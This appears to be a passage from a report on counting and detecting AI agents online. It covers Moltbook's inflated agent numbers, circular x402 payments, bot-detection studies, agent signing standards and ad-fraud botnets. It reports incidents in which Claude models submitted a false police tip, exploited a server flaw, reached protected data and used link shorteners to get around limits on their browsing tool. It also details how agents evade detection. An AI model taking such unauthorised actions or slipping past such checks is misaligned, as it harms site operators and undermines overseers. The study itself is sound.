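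Surveys can cover things missing from all of these records, such as agents working inside a company's own systems, or a firm's reasons for not using them. In the United States, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI. The result is a share of businesses, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write a sign counts the same as a bank running thousands of agents. The headline question also covers AI in general, not just agents. For both reasons, the survey would give a poor estimate of agent use even if every firm answered accurately.

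Interviews provide more detail but are harder to generalise from. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses, all of which use Claude. The sample can show how adopters reorganise their work (they reported few layoffs but less hiring), but it cannot give an adoption rate. Anthropic (2026) has also begun to publish survey answers from its users alongside their usage data. Combining the two helps explain users' motives, but it still leaves out people who use no AI or only another company's.

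### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days it advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and commentators took the agents' posts about consciousness and religion as signs of an emerging machine society. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register unlimited agents with a short program. People could also post as agents, because the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

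Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of the activity on Moltbook ran without human prompting. Many agents there used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to read and perhaps post. Li reasoned that such an agent would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make them less regular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average to get the coefficient of variation. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 6 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 5 minutes, 20 hours, 10 minutes and 3 hours give well over 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

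| What was on Moltbook | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, by the site's count | 1.5 million |
| Agents that posted or commented in Li's 14 days of data | 55,932 |
| Human owners in the exposed database | About 17,000 |
| Accounts with enough posts for Li to classify | 9,838 |
| Of those, accounts with regular, machine-like timing | 1,510 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, though Li's method could not classify agents that posted rarely. Of the accounts it could classify, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced and 29.9 percent fell in between. Activity was as concentrated as ownership. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments, coordinating their timing to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened.

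Li's method treats irregular timing as a sign of human prompting and regular timing as a sign of autonomy, but either can mislead. An owner can write a message and schedule it for every four hours, and an agent left alone may respond to events at odd times. Li compared the timing results with promotional language in the posts and with the owners' profiles, and neither matched. Li takes this as evidence that the measures capture different kinds of human influence, but it also means that they do not confirm one another. The main support for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, far more than usual. That fits Li's account, since someone who often prompts an agent would notice the outage sooner, but an owner can watch an agent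 closely without writing its posts.

Other researchers are less confident than Li that outsiders can settle the question. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that public posts alone make it hard to tell an agent's own decisions from its user's prompting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found people bypassing the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting, commenting and voting rates shifted, sometimes overnight, when the platform changed its instructions to agents. A jump in activity on such a site could therefore come from an edit to one instruction file, without any new agents or owners.

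### Payments that go in a circle

Payments over x402 show the limits of using money to count agents, though money might seem a firmer basis than registrations, which cost almost nothing on Moltbook. When a program asks for a paid service, the server answers with a price. The program signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the server sends the data once the payment checks out. A public blockchain records the amount, the time and the two addresses, so anyone can add up the payments without trusting a company's summary.

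The blockchain does not record who owns the addresses, whether the buyer was an AI agent or whether the service was worth anything. Self-dealing, in which the same person pays and receives, has inflated the payment totals on x402. Suppose someone puts $10 in one address, uses it to make 100 payments of 10 cents to another address they own, and sends the $10 back. If they do this 100 times in total, the public record contains 10,000 purchases worth $1,000, and the person still has the $10, less any transaction fees.

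Someone may do this to make a new service look popular or to raise the price of a related token. A developer may do it to test software. The total is misleading in both cases, though only the first is meant to deceive.

In ad fraud, a real advertiser pays for the fake audience and so has a reason to check the bill. In circular payments between agents, nobody involved loses money, so none of them will complain. The payment total misleads people who read it as a measure of demand, such as investors and researchers.

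Analysts can look for money that returns to its starting point, or for two addresses that received their first funds from the same place. Counting only money that the seller still holds a week later would reduce the $1,000 in the example to zero. A careful self-dealer can get around both tests by funding the addresses separately and leaving the money in the receiving address. The tests can also exclude real trade between businesses that regularly buy from each other. Analysts can use public data to dispute the volume figure, but someone still has to judge which payments count.

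### One false tip, seen from both ends

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, used a Philadelphia police website to offer an anonymous tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes from the form, "I may have information regarding this case," and adds that the name and contact fields were blank.

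Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department did not know about the message. Officers searched the website's tip records and found it marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

| | Anthropic's records | Police records |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unknown |
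| Why | A test task | Unknown |
| What happened to the tip | Unknown until the police checked | Marked as spam, never forwarded |
| Category | Unintended submission of a sensitive form | Spam |

A count of AI activity based on the police records would have missed this event, even though nobody had tried to deceive the police or conceal the model. The site's spam filter worked well for its own purpose but left no trace of an AI agent in the statistics. A count based only on Anthropic's records could not have shown whether a detective spent a day on the event.

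Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups such cases into four categories: Claude submitted forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a token or a fee should have protected, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact of the cases it had found "minimal". It notified each government agency involved but did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot ask the organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

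A provider can also miss events in its own logs. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. It reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, in transcripts the first search had not covered, so only a wider search could have found it. The company then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found the same four cases and no others as serious.

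### Two counters on one event

In advertising, too, the seller has complete records and a financial interest in the total. A verification company partly remedies this by keeping its own count. If the publisher reports a million impressions and the verification company reports 900,000, they can compare records by day and by page to find the source of the difference. The advertiser can insist on this because it is paying.

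The second counter has its own interests and makes errors, but both sides are trying to count the same thing, so a gap between their counts is informative.

Figures on AI agents rarely allow such a comparison. Meta counts accounts, Cloudflare counts requests and Forter counts orders, so a gap between two of their figures may not be evidence that either is wrong. Matching the records would require both ends to store the same details, such as the page and time that could connect a transcript to a tip on the police website. HUMAN, Cloudflare and Forter can all count a provider's agents from outside, but each sees only part of the activity and sells services to the businesses that agents visit.

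Advertisers can also demand access by making their spending depend on a publisher accepting outside tags. By contrast, the only check on Moltbook's number of agents was possible because a security mistake let Wiz read the table of owners. If Moltbook had configured its database properly, the public would have had the 1.5 million figure but no list of owners to compare it with.

Some AI companies have started to let outsiders look at their records. While assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found the transcripts that its July search had missed.

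## Telling agents apart from people

Few organisations that count agents can read an AI provider's transcripts, so most have to identify agents from other evidence. Looking up an address in a list takes almost no effort, while other methods can take an analyst days.

### Lists of known machines

The Alliance for Audited Media maintains the industry's list of known crawlers, the IAB/ABC International Spiders and Bots List, for IAB Tech Lab. The list works only for programs that identify themselves. A browsing agent usually runs in Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, and sends much the same user-agent string as any Chrome user.

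TAG's list of data-centre addresses can catch a program that hides its name but runs on a rented server. According to the Media Rating Council, the list covers only addresses where nobody expects human visitors, so it leaves out those with mixed use. Some employers route their staff's browsing through a data centre, and some people browse on a virtual machine, a rented computer they control remotely. If an address carried 900 visits a day from office workers and 100 from a bot, listing it would remove nine real visits for every fake one.

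Bots can therefore hide among the people who share an address. To make this harder, the council requires accredited organisations to filter invalid traffic from addresses belonging to the three largest hosting companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Organisations can compile these addresses from information already available. They remove only addresses that have consistently produced invalid traffic, and they make exceptions for legitimate users. The council calls filtering these three companies a starting point, and it also requires organisations to look for smaller data centres.

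An organisation may use its own list if it can show an auditor that the list works at least as well as the industry's. The council still encourages shared lists, because general filtration is meant to keep different companies' counts of the same campaign close together.

Lists do poorly against browsing agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites with different defences and sent 12 tools to them, including six AI agents. Filtering by user-agent string stopped only one tool, a scraper called scrapy that obeys a site's stated rules by default. The researchers also looked up the addresses that the agents used:

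| Agent | Where it ran | Addresses that belonged to hosting companies |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, stealth mode | Cloud | 98% |
| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | 88% |
| Browser Use, normal mode | Cloud | 2% |
| Skyvern | Cloud | 1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and other local agents | The researchers' own computers | 0% |

Skyvern and the normal mode of Browser Use route their traffic through residential proxies, which pass requests through home internet connections. A count based on data-centre addresses would therefore include most of ChatGPT Agent's visits and almost none of Skyvern's, although both run on rented servers. In the same test, Cloudflare's free bot filter let through cURL, a download tool that identifies itself by name, because the filter acted only on known data centres and the request came from a university's connection.

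### Checks on a single visit

Parameter checks flag values that a real visit would not produce, such as a user-agent string that matches no known browser, an empty required field, or an ad slot that measures one pixel by one pixel. Other checks look at speed and repetition, for example when a visitor loads 600 articles in a minute or clicks exactly every ten seconds. The Media Rating Council requires companies to have evidence for each of these rules and to keep it for a year after they retire the rule.

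One check is for sessions that cannot display an image, such as those of automated browsers that run without a screen but still report that an ad has appeared. Measurement organisations have to remove these impressions, except those from people who have switched images off and from audio players, which do not need a screen.

These checks work on the simplest AI visitors. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their tests because these usually fetch a page without running its code, which makes them trivial to detect. An agent that operates a full browser loads the images and runs the code, and it may work no faster than a person. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents typically finished each task within three minutes, but Skyvern took up to ten to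 book the flight, so a limit on pages per minute would not have flagged it.

### Contradictions and habits

Methods for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic compare many signals, often over a longer period. One approach checks whether the details a browser reports, such as its version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, could all belong to the same device. Together, these details are called a browser fingerprint. Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Command+V. Crawl4AI, an open-source tool in the other experiment, sent a user-agent string with an older version number than the one its browser gave to the page's code.

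Disguising an agent can introduce contradictions. Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI and Browser Use passed Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, in their normal modes but failed it in stealth mode. Crawl4AI's stealth mode also reported a nonstandard notification setting.

An agent's connection can also help identify it. Before a page loads, the browser sends the site a list of the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies between programs. ChatGPT Agent's list was unlike that of any other tool in the test, so a classifier could recognise the agent from the list alone.

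Behaviour over time can reveal a program even when its browser details are perfectly consistent. People move the mouse in a continuous path, but the agents that Wang and colleagues studied produced a single movement at the spot where they clicked. The agents also entered text differently from people. ChatGPT Agent, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas pasted whole passages, while Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one step, but it switched to typing at less than a millisecond per key when the researchers asked for keystrokes in the forum task. An agent's habits can therefore depend on what its user tells it.

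A verification company can also check a suspicion against activity on other sites. A device that opens a few articles looks normal to one publisher, but a company with tags on 300 sites may see it open a few articles on each of them within an hour. This comparison helps less with shopping agents, because an agent buying one pair of shoes may visit no more sites than the shopper would have. Analysts also investigate unexplained patterns by hand, such as thousands of supposedly unrelated devices sharing a rare screen size, to find rules that software can apply.

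### Signals that join the lists, and signals that disappear

Once an investigation produces findings that others can look up, companies without specialist knowledge can use them too. Suppose a detection company traces odd traffic patterns to a small data centre. It may at first class the traffic as sophisticated invalid traffic, but the Media Rating Council expects it to report the addresses to the bodies that keep the industry's lists. When the addresses join a list, the traffic becomes general invalid traffic, and every accredited organisation has to filter it, including those that never paid for advanced detection. The council also expects to reclassify whole categories in this way, giving companies time to adapt.

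A company may keep a discovery private if it has evidence that sharing it would help operators work out its methods. Reclassifying invalid traffic also complicates comparisons over time. If 10,000 invalid impressions move into the general category, the general rate rises even though the traffic is unchanged.

A shared list could also cover agents that have a fixed trait. ChatGPT Agent, for example, reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores in both sets of tests, so the list could include that combination. The entry would stop working when OpenAI changed the configuration.

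Detectors also lose signals, because browsers and privacy laws increasingly limit access to IP addresses and detailed user-agent strings. Without the IP address, a company cannot check the data-centre list, and it may be unable to tell whether 50 page views came from one visitor or 50. In response, the Media Rating Council requires measurement organisations to assess at least once a year how far their detection relies on these signals, according to *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024). If privacy limits leave too little information to judge a visit, the organisations must report it as unknown rather than assume it is valid or invalid.

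This affects the decision rate, the share of measured events that the detector had enough information to judge. If a company can judge 800,000 of a million impressions, its decision rate is 80 percent. The council now requires companies to break this rate down by source and reason, and to separate out the unknowns caused by privacy restrictions. Companies that detect sophisticated traffic should also try to determine whether a signal is missing because of privacy compliance or an attempt to hide, which is hard because the two can look identical.

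### Naming the authorised sellers

The methods described so far all infer something that the other party has not stated or may have falsified. Authentication instead relies on a claim that can be checked. The advertising industry's best-known example is ads.txt, which IAB Tech Lab introduced in 2017 to combat fake sellers, who offered slots on worthless pages under the name of a respected publisher.

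A publisher that uses ads.txt posts a plain text file at a standard address on its website. Each line gives an exchange or other selling platform, the seller's account number there, and whether the publisher controls that account directly or has authorised a reseller. A news site's file might list account 4821 on one exchange. When a DSP receives an offer for an ad slot on the site, it checks the seller's account against the file. If the offer comes from account 9977, the DSP finds no matching line and can decline.

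This made a crude form of impersonation much harder wherever publishers posted the files and buyers checked them. It did nothing about fake visitors, because bots can load pages on the genuine news site, and the owner of a site built for bots can publish an accurate ads.txt file for it. A careless publisher may also authorise a dishonest reseller, and fraud operators later exploited such entries. A match also doesn't prove where the ad appeared. In 2024, Ivie and colleagues noted that the council's rules still did not explicitly tell detection companies to compare the site or app named in the bid with the one that received the ad.

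### Signing a request

A website that wants to authenticate an AI agent needs a claim about the visitor, not the seller. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. If the running-shoes assistant used it, the process would go as follows:

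1. The assistant's maker creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. When the assistant requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the shop's domain name, the web address of the public key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The shop, or a network company acting for it, fetches the public key from that address unless it already has a copy.
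4. It uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if somebody else's key produced the signature, if it was meant for a different shop, or if it has expired.

Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but only someone with the private key can produce a new valid signature, so an impostor claiming to be ChatGPT would fail the check. A valid signature proves only that the signer holds the private key matching a public key published at a particular web address. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at a new one.

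The signature does not identify whom the agent acts for either, so a thousand signed visits might come from a thousand shoppers or from one. The draft leaves users' identities out of its scope and warns that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track.

Someone who captures a signature may also be able to reuse it. A basic signature covers only the shop's domain, so it works on any page there until it expires. The recommended limit is 24 hours. Operators can reduce the risk by signing the page address as well. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told the IETF that he and a colleague worried the mechanism might be insufficient, and asked about tying the signature to the encrypted connection.

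A site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", as Meunier and Major put it. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, but Wang and colleagues report that Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern do not. A count of signed requests would therefore depend on how many agent makers have adopted signing as well as on how much people use agents.

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, adding information that the basic protocol leaves out. An agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in its directory. The signed text includes a tag that marks the request as browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a value the agent uses only once. Cloudflare, which checks signatures for merchants, rejects a request if it has recently seen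 the same nonce, so a copied signature is of little use.

According to VentureBeat, an agent in Visa's system can also send data showing whether its user already has an account with the merchant. This data tells the merchant something about the user, and the tag tells it a little about intent, but neither shows that the user asked for these shoes at this price.

Mastercard and Google designed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder, the cardholder's instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). In a dispute over a $160 purchase, the record could show that the shopper had set a $130 limit. The specification was still a version 0.1 draft in the copy of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* cited here.

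| What a valid record supports | Operator | Principal | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Has a key published at a known web address | Nothing | Nothing |
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent protocols | Registered with the card network | A link to a customer, if the agent supplies it | Browsing or paying |
| Verifiable Intent | The agent that dealt with the merchant | The cardholder who authorised it | The cardholder's instructions |

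In principle, someone could use records of the last kind to count principals. But Verifiable Intent shares with each party only the details it needs, so a merchant might not be able to count principals that way. Merchants may also have no signed record when an agent checks out through their ordinary pages.

### What the experiments found

Until signing is common, a site has to recognise most agents by their behaviour and browsers. Four studies published between May and July 2026 tested this, and all report excellent results under favourable conditions. Some results are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

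| Study | Agents tested | Human comparison | Best result | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, with several settings | Researchers using two Linux computers | 99.3% accuracy with all signals | 60% from addresses alone, 45% from connection data alone |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 1,000 sessions each | 56 students using their own computers | F1 of 1.00 with all signals | F1 of 0.63 from behaviour alone on an unfamiliar task |
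| Kang and colleagues | Six agents | People following the same instructions | 100% accuracy with all signals | F1 just above 0.60 after three requests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude, in 1,025 sessions | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Every agent session recognised | 30–39% of agents passed as human in three of four two-way detectors |

The last row of the table comes from *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, as most commercial systems do. Three of the four detectors classified roughly a third of Claude's sessions as human. Adding a third category for agents removed these errors. The detectors caught every session even when the researchers replayed recorded human mouse paths through the agent's browser.

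That result reflects the agent's tools more than it reflects AI. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation program that does not produce the stream of small movements a physical mouse does. The researchers say the detectors recognised this absence. An agent that moved the pointer by some other means might not leave the same trace. The people were also solving CAPTCHAs while Claude was filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so some of the apparent difference between human and agent may come from the tasks.

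The study shows that a detection rate can be misleading without the false positive rate. When the researchers used only the straightness of the cursor's path, the detector flagged every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent, including all the people and bots.

Wang and colleagues tested a detector on an unfamiliar task by training it on two of their three tasks and trying it on the third. When the detector used only behaviour, its F1 score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task left out. Adding browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores also drop when the detector mistakes one agent for another, so they do not measure how often agents pass for people. The detector's only possible labels were human and the seven agents it had been trained on, so it could not name a new one.

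Detection also takes time. In the same study, detection from behaviour alone took about three minutes to reach its best performance, and detection from all signals took about one. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built pages with features that bring out differences between agents, such as a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. Some agents read a page's code and others work from a picture of the screen, so they may find the button in different ways. Claude and Gemini made nearly identical network requests but used the mouse and keyboard differently. Such differences take several interactions to emerge, but an advertiser needs a decision about each impression, and a visitor may leave after loading one page.

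A blocked request can also mislead a site owner about whether the agent got in. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. The controls stopped only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot and probably recognised because it identifies itself. They also blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User that came from the companies' servers, but the agents running in local browsers still finished their tasks. The site's log would have shown blocked AI visitors, while the agents that got in would have looked like ordinary customers.

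None of the four studies measured how often its detector would mistake members of the public for agents. Students and researchers at their computers are a narrow sample of the public. People on phones produce no mouse paths, password managers fill in fields without keystrokes, and some people with disabilities navigate by keyboard or with software that clicks for them. A detector that treats missing mouse movement or keystrokes as proof of an agent could misclassify these people.

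### An agent in the shopper's own browser

The hardest case is an agent that works inside the browser a person already uses. Suppose the running-shoes shopper installs Claude for Chrome, an extension that can operate web pages, and asks it to finish the purchase. The request comes from the shopper's home internet address, which isn't on any data-centre list. Chrome makes the connection, so the encryption data match Chrome's. The screen, fonts and processor belong to a real laptop. The shop also receives the cookies that keep the shopper logged in and sees an account with years of orders.

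The experiments support this reasoning. When Fayolle and colleagues combined addresses with connection data, their classifier separated the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local ones. Browser details distinguished the local agents in the test, but Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all produced the same browser fingerprint on one Mac. The students' fingerprints did not overlap with the agents' because the students used their own computers, and the researchers caution that real users' fingerprints might overlap. An agent running as an extension in a student's browser would presumably have shared much of that student's fingerprint.

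That leaves behaviour, such as the missing mouse path and the instant typing. But if the shopper reads reviews for ten minutes and then lets the agent fill the basket in 20 seconds, the session still contains plenty of human movement. In the four studies, a person or a program carried out each session alone, so they did not test how well a detector finds 20 seconds of automation inside a human visit. A site would have to judge each stretch of activity separately, with less evidence for each.

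Signing is also difficult when the agent runs on a customer's laptop. If every laptop holds the private key, one customer can extract it and sign anything in the maker's name. The maker could instead sign each request on its own servers, which already receive much of what the agent sees if the model runs in the cloud. But the signatures would then identify its customers' agents to shops that may block them.

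## How fraud operators adapted to detection

Ad-fraud operators disguise their traffic as human because advertisers pay to reach people, whereas a shopper's agent may hide from a shop only because the shop would turn it away. The operators have been refining their disguises for two decades. Court papers and investigators' reports describe a repeated pattern in which detection companies came to rely on a signal and operators then learned to fake it.

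### Clicks spread thin

The simplest click fraud uses a script that repeatedly clicks on the same ads from one computer. An ad network can catch it by counting the clicks from each IP address, so operators began to spread their clicks over many addresses. Clickbot.A, discovered in 2006, did this with a botnet, a network of malware-infected computers controlled by one operator.

*The Anatomy of Clickbot.A*, by Google employees Daswani and Stoppelman, explains how the botnet made money. Its operator posed as a small search engine, showed ads supplied by larger ones and collected a share of the price of each click. A central server limited each IP address to 20 clicks in total, so 100,000 infected machines could produce 2 million clicks without any one address standing out.

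Swa Frantzen, who investigated incidents for the security organisation SANS, reported the botnet that May after finding that its control page had no password. Based on that page, just over 100 machines appeared to be infected. A month later, two security companies put the number above 100,000.

Ad networks could also see whether a visitor bought anything, which was a stronger signal than the click. Suppose a website sends an advertiser 100 real visitors and 10 of them buy. If the site adds 100 fake clicks, the share of its clicks that lead to a purchase falls from 10 to 5 percent. The network can then halve the price it pays the site per click, which cancels out the gain from the fake clicks.

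The operators of ZeroAccess, a botnet dating from 2009, found a way around this. One part of the botnet opened a hidden browser and clicked on ads, but it never bought anything. A later part waited until the computer's owner searched and clicked on a result, then sent the owner to a related advertiser's site instead. The advertiser received a real visitor who might well buy, and the operators were paid for the click.

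Pearce, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, measured the botnet by combining records of its membership and its operators' instructions with click data from a large ad network. They also looked for accounts whose traffic changed in December 2013, when Microsoft, working with the FBI and Europol, cut off the servers that ran the click fraud. They found 54 accounts that got most of their traffic from ZeroAccess. From these they estimated about a million fraudulent clicks and $100,000 in losses a day, a figure they call coarse. Microsoft (2013) estimated losses of $2.7 million a month, or about $90,000 a day.

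Microsoft counted more than 800,000 ZeroAccess-infected computers active on any given day and did not expect to eliminate the botnet. Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again* reports that the click fraud resumed on a smaller scale after a six-month pause.

### Addresses that looked like homes

Bots that run on rented servers are cheaper to manage than infected home computers, but a list of data-centre addresses can expose them. Methbot's operators responded by disguising the addresses. Most of the detail comes from a US indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. The indictment's figures are allegations, although a jury later convicted the man accused of leading the scheme.

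According to the indictment, the defendants rented more than 1,900 servers in Dallas and elsewhere between September 2014 and December 2016. They leased more than 650,000 IP addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers appeared to be home computers. Associated Press' *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam* (2016) names Comcast, AT&T and Verizon among the internet providers they imitated. The software on the servers simulated mouse movements and scrolling, paused videos partway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. It loaded ads on fake pages under the names of more than 5,000 real websites.

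White Ops, now HUMAN Security, first noticed Methbot's activity in September 2015 and saw it surge in October 2016, according to Security Affairs' *MethBot advertising fraud campaign is making up to $5M Revenue per Day*. The company disclosed the operation that December. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that White Ops published more than 570,000 of the operation's IP addresses and valued them at about $4 million. White Ops had not seen data centres impersonate home connections before.

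Investigators and prosecutors gave very different figures for the money involved in Methbot. White Ops multiplied the number of fake video views Methbot could produce by an average price of $13 per thousand. Krebs on Security gives the result as $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that businesses paid a little over $7 million during the whole scheme, which Methbot would have earned in three days at White Ops's lowest estimate. White Ops assumed Methbot sold every view it could produce, while prosecutors had to allege payments they could prove. As with its 2014 projection, White Ops also stood to gain from a high figure.

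White Ops and Google found the next large operation, which they named 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), while they were assessing Methbot. According to their report, *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), it first looked like an ordinary, low-volume bot running on infected home computers. It grew in 2017 until it was producing billions of bid requests a day.

The indictment dates 3ve's main scheme from December 2015, a year before White Ops published its findings on Methbot, and accuses one defendant of taking part in both operations. 3ve was therefore not simply a response to Methbot's exposure. It did not need to register IP addresses falsely, as Methbot had, because many of its addresses really were residential. One part of 3ve opened hidden browsers on infected home computers. Another ran its bots in data centres and passed their traffic through infected computers or through blocks of addresses taken over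 from companies.

The public figures for 3ve's size measure several different things. Some come from *3ve*, an alert issued by the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 700,000 | Infected computers active at one time | Estimate by Google and White Ops |
| More than 1 million | Addresses controlled at the peak | Estimate by Google and White Ops |
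| More than 1.7 million | Different addresses in a ten-day sample | DHS and FBI |
| More than 1.7 million | Infected computers used between December 2015 and October 2018 | Indictment |
| 3 billion to 12 billion or more | Bid requests a day at the peak | Estimate by Google and White Ops |
| More than $29 million | Payments for ads that nobody saw | Indictment |

An internet provider may give the same home computer several addresses in ten days, so 1.7 million addresses could belong to far fewer computers. The alert and the indictment give the same number, one for addresses and the other for computers, and one of them may have mislabelled it. The largest number in the table is the least useful for estimating losses, because a bid request only offers ad space for sale. Google and White Ops caution that more requests did not necessarily mean higher charges to advertisers.

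According to the indictment, the operators' servers also checked whether security companies had flagged an infected computer. Google and White Ops noticed that the operators changed their code soon after each surge in activity, and that when someone blocked them in one place they reappeared in another. The malware looked for signs of security software, and it would not run on the investigators' computers until they worked this out.

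The easiest weakness to detect in the ad-fraud operation 3ve was the sellers' identity. In early 2018, 80 percent of its bid requests came from sellers that the impersonated websites had not listed in their ads.txt files. Buyers who checked the files could have avoided those requests without identifying any bots, but they would still have received the other 20 percent.

### Phones posing as televisions

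Television advertising is expensive, and internet-connected televisions send detectors less information than web browsers do. The Media Rating Council warned in its 2020 standard that the code and cookies that detect invalid traffic on websites may not work in television apps. Some services also insert ads into the video on a central server, which reports the ads on behalf of many households, so a filter for data-centre addresses could remove all those viewers. The standard added requirements for these cases. MediaPost's *MRC 'Modernizes' 5-Year-Old Invalid Traffic Standards* reports that the council saw ad fraud as a continuous arms race.

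PARETO, an operation that HUMAN found in 2020 and announced in April 2021, exploited this shortage of information. The operators disguised nearly a million infected Android phones as smart TVs and other devices. They used dozens of mobile apps to imitate more than 6,000 television apps and produced an average of 650 million ad requests a day, by HUMAN's count.

VASTFLUX, which HUMAN made public in January 2023, ran on real people's phones, so its operators did not need to fake devices. They bought ordinary ad slots inside apps and used them to load more video ads behind the visible one, where the phone's owner could not see them. HUMAN estimated that the scheme generated 12 billion bid requests a day at its peak.

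In the BADBOX schemes, devices were compromised before their owners bought them or soon after. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes more than 10 million televisions and other devices running an open-source version of Android without Google's protections. Many came with preinstalled malware, and criminals used them for large-scale ad fraud. Google investigated with HUMAN and Trend Micro, another security company. A detector that looks for changes in a device's behaviour would have trouble here, because it might have no record of the device behaving normally.

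The botnet Kimwolf was still spreading at the beginning of 2026. Krebs on Security (2026), using data from the security company Synthient, reports that it had infected more than 2 million devices, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security. Kimwolf relays other people's traffic through its victims' internet connections, including ad fraud, account takeover attempts and mass copying of websites, so traffic from a home IP address may not come from anyone who lives there. Some commercial AI agents also browse through home connections, so an online shop could see the same kind of address for a shopper, an infected TV box and an agent running in the cloud.

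### Why detectors keep quiet

The Media Rating Council requires accredited companies to filter out fake traffic after ads are delivered, because blocking a bot tips off its operator. Suppose an operator sends 10,000 visits, 1,000 in each of ten disguises. If buyers refuse to bid on visits they recognise as fake, the operator can see within minutes that three disguises earn nothing, and drop them. If the ads run and a measurement organisation removes the fake impressions later, the operator may learn only that 3,000 of the 10,000 did not count.

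The Media Rating Council applies this reasoning even to bots that identify themselves, which seem safe to block. In its 2025 memorandum, the council explains that companies often base blocking on all their evidence, not just the public lists. If such a bot is blocked in some situations and admitted in others, its operator could therefore learn about the private part of the method. Platforms that block using only the public lists take less risk, because the operator learns only what was already public.

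As a compromise, a company can mark a visit as invalid before the sale but let the ad run anyway. The operator notices nothing, and the company still excludes the impression from the count. But the ad is wasted, and whether the advertiser pays for it depends on the contract.

Removing fake traffic later would not help much if operators could read the detailed results, so the Media Rating Council also restricts who sees them:

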